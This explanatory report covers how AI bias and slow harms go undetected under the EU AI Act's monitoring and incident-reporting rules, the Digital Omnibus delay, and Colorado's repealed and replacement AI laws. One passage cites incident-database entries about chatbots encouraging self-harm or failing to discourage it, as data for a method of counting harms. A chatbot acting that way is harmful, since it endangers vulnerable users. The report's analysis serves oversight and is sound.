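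The assessment could help a university identify which applicants are most at risk and plan checks on their results, but it does not require the university to test the tool on real cases. The university has to update the assessment only if it considers that something has changed, and it may not notice drift.

### Would anyone know that a serious incident had happened?

According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

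The last of these could cover a biased hiring tool, because EU law prohibits discrimination at work. The definition is therefore wider than the categories in US adverse-event reports on medical devices, which have no category for poor performance in one ethnic group. But it is still poorly suited to harm that builds up slowly and is visible only in statistics.

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. Each employer that uses it gets 100 applications from men and 100 from women a month. By the same standards as the earlier sample-size example, detecting the gap takes

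n = 2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

men and as many women. One employer would need about 16 months to collect that many, and by then the tool would have wrongly turned down about 78 women there. If 50 employers use the tool, the total is about 3,900. A developer that pooled the records of all 50, comparing men with women within each job, would have enough data in ten days.

Deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, so a woman whose application is rejected will know that a tool was involved. But she won't see the gap between the tool's recommendations for men and women, and neither will the authority until somebody reports it. In practice, only the developer could find it soon, and only if it collects applicants' sex and the tool's recommendations from its customers.

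The reporting deadlines start later still. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer must report once it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, an incident, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several countries. Because the limit runs from when the developer or deployer becomes aware, a biased tool sold across Europe could go unnoticed for more than a year before the two-day limit begins.

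Awareness is also partly a legal judgement, because an employer can sometimes justify a difference in selection rates. A developer that finds a gap of five percentage points may sincerely conclude that it has found no breach and so has nothing to report. Industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague, according to DLA Piper (2025). The Commission published draft guidance to clarify them, along with a reporting template, and took comments until November 2025 (Latham & Watkins, 2025). It would help to specify how large a gap must be before a developer has to report it, even if nobody has yet settled whether the gap is lawful.

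If the tumour software misses a cancer and a patient is harmed, the manufacturer reports it to the medical device authorities instead. EU device law also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which is closer to what is needed to detect slow harms. But these reports, like the FDA's database, cover only incidents that somebody has noticed.

### The duty to keep looking

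Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, developers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This post-deployment monitoring is meant to stop developers from avoiding incident reports by not looking for problems, and it is the part of the Act most likely to uncover an opaque harm.

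How much monitoring uncovers will depend on details that the Act leaves open. Under the Act, the data "may be provided by deployers", so a developer that needs hiring results from 50 employers may struggle to get them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act also doesn't specify how to analyse the data. One developer could compare selection rates for each job every month, while another counts customer complaints once a year.

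The Commission originally had to write a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let developers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. Some flexibility makes sense because a hiring tool and a tumour detector need different measures, but an authority can't compare two hiring tools that use different measures. A common minimum for each use, such as selection rates by sex for every job with enough applicants, would have allowed comparison while letting developers choose their other measures.

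### Permission to use sensitive data

Checking for bias requires knowing which group people belong to. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a developer can compare men with women under ordinary data rules, but the restrictions apply to comparing ethnic groups.

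The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to developers and deployers of all other AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that bias can also come from what deployers do and from systems outside the high-risk class. A hospital that wants to repeat the US study of care management could now rely on this permission.

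An organisation may use the data only when this is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the task. The Commission had proposed "necessary", but Parliament and the Council raised the threshold, according to Cuatrecasas' *EU Official Journal publishes Digital Omnibus on AI, amending AI Act* (2026). The organisation must protect the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

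These protections are sensible, since a list of applicants' ethnicity or illnesses could itself be used to discriminate. But two of them make monitoring harder. The data must be deleted after a correction, so they have to be collected again to check whether the bias has returned. No other party may receive or access the data, so an employer apparently could not send applicants' ethnicity to the developer or let an outside auditor examine it. Each employer could instead count recommendations by group and share only the totals, much as hospitals do in federated evaluation. Totals for rare groups might still identify someone, so small employers would have to leave those groups out.

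The permission also does not require deployers, or developers of systems outside the high-risk class, to look for bias. And it does not help when nobody has collected the necessary data. The pymetrics researchers had this problem even in the United States, where employers routinely ask applicants for their race.

### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay rests on missing *harmonised standards*, the technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into specific tests. For instance, the Act requires a suitable level of accuracy, but a developer needs to know how to measure accuracy and for which groups. A developer that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Both the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were late. The Omnibus concludes that keeping the August 2026 date would have increased costs without good reason.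 According to Cooley, industry and member states had raised concerns about the pace.

This argument is strongest for self-assessment. Without a standard, each developer would choose its own test of bias, and an authority would have little basis for rejecting it. Companies might also have paid for compliance work that they had to repeat once the standards were available.

The case for the delay is weaker for monitoring, because an employer does not need a European standard to count how many men and women its software recommends. Those counts would also have helped the people writing the standards. The delay leaves stand-alone systems without these duties for another 16 months, and any hidden harm can grow in that time.

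The Commission had proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

The most serious objection is that each month of delay increases the number of exempt products. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date, December 2027, is exempt until its design changes significantly. Once the developer has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model to new customers. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline.

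Many companies will lose the exemption because they update their software often. But a product that nobody updates can keep it, even though an old model is especially vulnerable to drift. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a public university's admissions tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are never updated. A supermarket's recruitment tool may never have to comply if it stays unchanged.

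It is also unclear whether the duties to monitor and report have been postponed. The Omnibus postponed the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets their requirements. The monitoring and reporting duties, in Articles 72 and 73, are in another chapter, which still starts to apply on 2 August 2026. But developers can argue that a duty concerning high-risk systems has little effect until the classification rules apply.

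### What 480 public incidents show

Because the monitoring duty is so new, researchers have looked for signs of monitoring in past failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) examined 480 cases from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. The sample excludes scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. In 77.1% of the cases, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Organisations' own monitoring had detected 24 of the incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought the other 456 to light.

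The 77.1% does not mean that three-quarters of these organisations failed to monitor their systems, because software coded the cases by searching the reports for keywords, and a journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice may never ask how the company tests it. The figure also isn't a rate of lawbreaking, because most of the incidents happened before the duty's original start date, and many involved systems or countries that it would not cover. The researchers distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding.

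Of the 24 incidents in the study that internal monitoring found, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, against 5.3% of the rest. This comparison is close to circular, because the software counted how an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so incidents found by internal monitoring were bound to score well. Mumtaz and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that monitoring helps organisations to govern their systems, though they warn that well-run organisations may simply do more of both.

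The 5% is also likely to be too low, because a company that finds a fault and fixes it quietly has no reason to tell a journalist. Nobody knows what proportion of internally detected faults becomes public. If it were one in 50, and every fault found by outsiders became public, the 24 cases would represent 1,200, and internal monitoring would have found 72% of all faults. The study does support the narrower conclusion that when an AI failure becomes news, someone outside the organisation has usually noticed it first. Opaque harms are among the least likely to become news that way.

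### Counting use as well as incidents

Official reports under Article 73 should eventually be a better source than news stories, because developers will have to file them. National authorities must pass each report to the Commission, which will then hold them all. But Mengesha and colleagues object that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

Even a complete count of incidents would be hard to interpret without figures on how much the systems are used. If reports about hiring tools rise from 40 to 60 in a year while the number of applications the tools screen triples, incidents per application have halved. If the number of applications stays the same, incidents per application have risen by half.

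Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing how fast each is growing. Where the evidence is too poor for even a rough estimate, they say analysts should report that instead of treating missing data as evidence of safety. Their test case shows why counting reports is not enough. They searched the same incident database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of cases in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because a few entries each described many conversations.

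The Commission could use its monitoring template to ask for the number of decisions, by use and by country. Developers of hiring and admissions tools could easily supply these figures, since their software already processes every application. The figures would make later incident reports far more informative.

### General AI authorities or sector regulators

Under the Act, national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that if the same company or group developed both a system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the system and will receive the incident reports on it. National authorities still supervise medical devices even in these cases, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

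Nearly identical products can have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises a recruitment tool sold by the maker of the large language model it runs on, but a national authority supervises one that another company builds on the same model. A fault in the model could produce reports to both authorities, and somebody would have to connect them.

A good argument for a general AI authority is that one team could notice that a fault in a hiring tool also affects an admissions tool, while separate regulators for work and education might each see a few odd cases. The authority could also pool scarce technical staff and cover fields such as recruitment that often have no regulator of their own.

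A sector regulator is more likely than a general AI inspector to know what a correct decision looks like. The general inspector would need medical experts to help choose a definition of sepsis, for example. Sector regulators may also have powers over hospitals or schools, which hold the data on outcomes, while an authority that deals mainly with developers sees documents about the software.

Evidence on which arrangement works better is indirect. The consumer agency that enforces New York City's hiring law missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found. This suggests that specialist knowledge helps, but the agency also received no new resources for the law, which may also explain what it missed. Sector knowledge is not enough on its own. Ofqual knew exams well but still built the failed 2020 grading model, and the FDA knows medical devices but lacks the outcome data that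 hospitals hold.

Staffing is a problem for both. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and money needed to supervise autonomous AI. Authorities will need many of the same specialists to test a hiring model. The introductory recitals of the Omnibus say that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff, but they don't themselves set a budget.

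Article 77 of the Act is meant to link the two kinds of regulator. An equality body that suspects a hiring tool of discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority for the documents that the Act requires, and the authority must obtain them from the developer or deployer if necessary. The equality body also keeps any power it already has to demand information directly. Access to these documents could spare rejected applicants years of litigation over records. But the right covers only documents created or kept under the Act, so if the developer never compared the tool's results for different ethnic groups, there may be no such comparison to obtain.

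Sharing the work therefore makes more sense than choosing one kind of regulator. Sector regulators and equality bodies would decide which outcomes and groups matter, and a general authority would supply the testing staff and combine results from different countries. Either kind of regulator would also need the power to make deployers link an AI system's outputs to what happened to people afterwards. Without that power, even a well-staffed authority would know little beyond what the developer chose to measure.

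## Colorado's AI law, repealed before it took effect

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI. The law would have made employers, schools and health-care organisations look for discrimination in the systems they used. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. Its replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives people rights over individual decisions, such as an explanation and a chance to correct their data, but does not require organisations to look for discrimination.

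### What the first law would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" from the use of an AI system. It covered important decisions in fields such as employment, education and health care. According to the National Law Review, the law required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination.

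The law would have required deployers to have a risk management programme and to complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system, repeated every year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, its data, its risk of discrimination, and how the deployer measured its performance and planned to monitor it. Deployers would also have had to check each system for discrimination every year. Any developer or deployer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

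These duties fell on organisations that hold records of everyone they assess, including the people they accept. But the law did not specify a test, so an employer could have written an assessment without comparing selection rates. As with the EU's incident reports, an employer that did find a gap could have decided it was lawful and reported nothing.

### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, they postponed that date to 30 June 2026, according to an update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*.

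In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the law in federal court. On 27 April the court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the case (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Such an order does not decide whether a law is valid. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer. The firm adds that a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws had complicated matters.

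It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed to the repeal. Legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024, and the replacement had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The lawsuit was continuing in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the lawsuit could delay the new law too.

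### The case against the first law

Businesses criticised the risk programmes and impact assessments as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM, another law firm. The objection is strongest for small deployers. The law excused those with fewer than 50 employees from most of the paperwork, provided they did not train the system on their own data, but a company with 60 employees was not exempt. In the earlier New York example, an auditor needed 384 men and 384 women to detect a gap at the four-fifths line. If the 60-person company received applications from 100 men and 100 women a year, it would have paid for three yearly assessments before it had that much data. This is a better argument for making the developer do the statistical test than for dropping it, since a developer can pool results from many customers.

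The law was also vague, because an employer could not tell from the term "reasonable care" whether an impact ratio of 0.75 was acceptable. Companies that followed certain steps would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption. They would have had some certainty about what paperwork was required, but little about which results were acceptable.

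Colorado's AI law never took effect, so nobody can measure what companies would have spent to comply or how much discrimination they would have found.

### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps most of the first law's individual rights but drops its duties to look for discrimination.

| | 2024 law (never in force) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
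| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes, for most deployers | No |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | No |
| Notice that a tool is in use | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
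| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years | Whatever is needed to show compliance, for three years |

Developers must also tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it. Davis Polk, a law firm, calls these duties "decidedly narrower" than reasonable care. A developer that has never compared results by group may have no known limitations to disclose.

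Some parts of the new law are broader than the old one. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that it applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. The law also cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a developer can't shift that liability by contract to the employers that buy its tool.

### Special treatment for schools and medicine

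Schools covered by the federal law on student records can use their existing procedures for notices, corrections and appeals. The new law also excludes "classroom personalization" and routine student support that does not materially influence an important decision. It would therefore not normally cover an AI tutor, or a dropout score like Wisconsin's if counsellors used it only to offer extra help. The law would probably apply if a school used the same score to decide who could enter a selective course.

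The exemptions for medicine are much wider. Hospitals, clinics and health insurers covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but they have to explain more fully only when a tool helps decide who qualifies for financial assistance. Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt too.

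A Colorado hospital would thus have to give patients little more than a general notice if it used the care-management algorithm from the 2019 study or a sepsis model, whether or not the FDA treats the sepsis model as a device. Hospitals can reasonably say that federal law already requires them to look for discrimination in some of these tools. But the federal "model card" requirements for predictive software end in the same week that Colorado's law takes effect.

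### The attorney general's rules

The law applies only to tools that "materially influence" a decision, and leaves the attorney general to clarify that phrase. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two definitions in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026). The first would have excluded only tools with a trivial effect on the outcome. The second could also exclude a tool if other information played a significantly larger role. The department chose the second in its October draft, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

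Even the narrower definition seems to cover more than New York City's. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of an employer that weighs a tool's score the same as its interviewers' scores. The employer still has to explain the rejection under the Colorado draft, but in New York it could skip the audit.

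*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Weiser adopted final rules on 19 November. Under these rules, if a recruiter sees an applicant's score before or while making a decision, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision unless the employer rebuts this with evidence.

Crenshaw had objected to a similar presumption in the October draft because it would cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool. Such reviewers exist, but in the experiment with 528 participants, people followed the AI's advice almost exactly. The presumption rightly puts the burden on the employer, because an employer can keep evidence of how its reviewers work and an outsider can't tell an independent reviewer from one who just follows the tool.

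At the October hearing, business groups also asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

### A thousand true explanations

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a large employer that uses a screening tool. Of these, 1,500 are under 40 and 500 are 40 or over. The employer rejects 600 of the younger applicants (40%) and 400 of the older ones (80%). Each of the 1,000 rejected applicants receives an accurate letter. A 52-year-old woman learns from hers that the tool gave her 61 points, that the cut-off was 70, and that the main reason was a gap in her employment.

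She checks her file and finds that the gap is real, so she has no false data to correct, and the law gives her no right to correct the score. If she asks for human review, the reviewer will find that the letter was accurate. Neither she nor the reviewer can see that the employer rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones.

Even if all 1,000 rejected applicants compared their letters, they could wrongly conclude that younger people were doing worse, because younger people received 600 of the letters. The 1,000 successful applicants, of whom 900 were under 40 and 100 were older, received no letters because the law requires an explanation only after an adverse decision. Including them shows that 80% of older applicants were rejected, compared with 40% of younger ones.

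The letters are still useful because they can reveal a legally risky reason for a rejection. The August draft required deployers to disclose any inference behind a rejection, such as assumptions about a job applicant's socioeconomic status based partly on where the applicant lived. A letter disclosing such an inference would be better evidence than the fact that Derek Mobley was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

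Applicants can also ask for the name of the tool and its developer. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs got a list of customers about eight years after Mobley's first applications. A Colorado applicant could learn within weeks that the same product had scored her at five companies. But this information helps most when the stated reason for a rejection looks suspicious, and a reason like a gap in employment doesn't look suspicious.

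### How the records could show the pattern

Defenders of the new law can reply that it does more than grant individual rights. Appeals will produce evidence, deployers must keep records for three years, and the attorney general can investigate. Each could help reveal the group pattern, but only if people do more than the law requires.

Suppose a tenth of the rejected applicants ask for human review, 60 of them under 40 and 40 older. Reviewers overturn three of the younger applicants' rejections (5%) and six of the older ones' (15%). At one employer, that difference could easily be chance. If ten employers using the same tool had the same results, the totals would be 30 of 600 and 60 of 400, a difference chance would almost never produce. The August draft required employers to record each reviewer's decision and reasons, but not the applicant's age, so someone would have to collect the records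 from all ten employers and add each applicant's age. Reviewers would also have to be willing to disagree with the tool, and employers would have to offer enough reviews, though they can refuse a review if it is not commercially reasonable.

The three-year records could give a more direct answer, because an employer's files can cover successful applicants too. But the law requires only records that show compliance, and its examples are version numbers, logs of changes and notes on fixes. An employer could apparently comply without keeping anyone's age, race or sex alongside the tool's scores.

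Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. An employer that sent 1,000 accurate letters and honoured every request would have complied with the act, however large the gap between age groups. A case about the gap would have to rest on older discrimination laws. According to Crenshaw, the department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and a hidden disparity is rarely intentional. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

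The attorney general could find the pattern only if employers kept every applicant's score, outcome and relevant group. His staff would also have to request those records without waiting for a complaint, and compare groups within each job. He can write rules for the whole act, but the Chamber already argues that the draft rules go beyond the statute, so a rule requiring counts by group would probably face a challenge.

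The department has considered smaller steps. In its August draft, it said developers should tell deployers how to monitor a tool, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate. It also asked the public whether developers should have to disclose their tests or admit they had done none. That admission would at least warn buyers, but it would not require anyone to run the tests.

The legislature could close the gap by requiring larger employers to count acceptances and rejections by group for each job every year, and requiring developers to pool the counts for smaller employers. The employer in the example would then see the 40% and 80% rejection rates in its first yearly count, even if no applicant had asked for a review.
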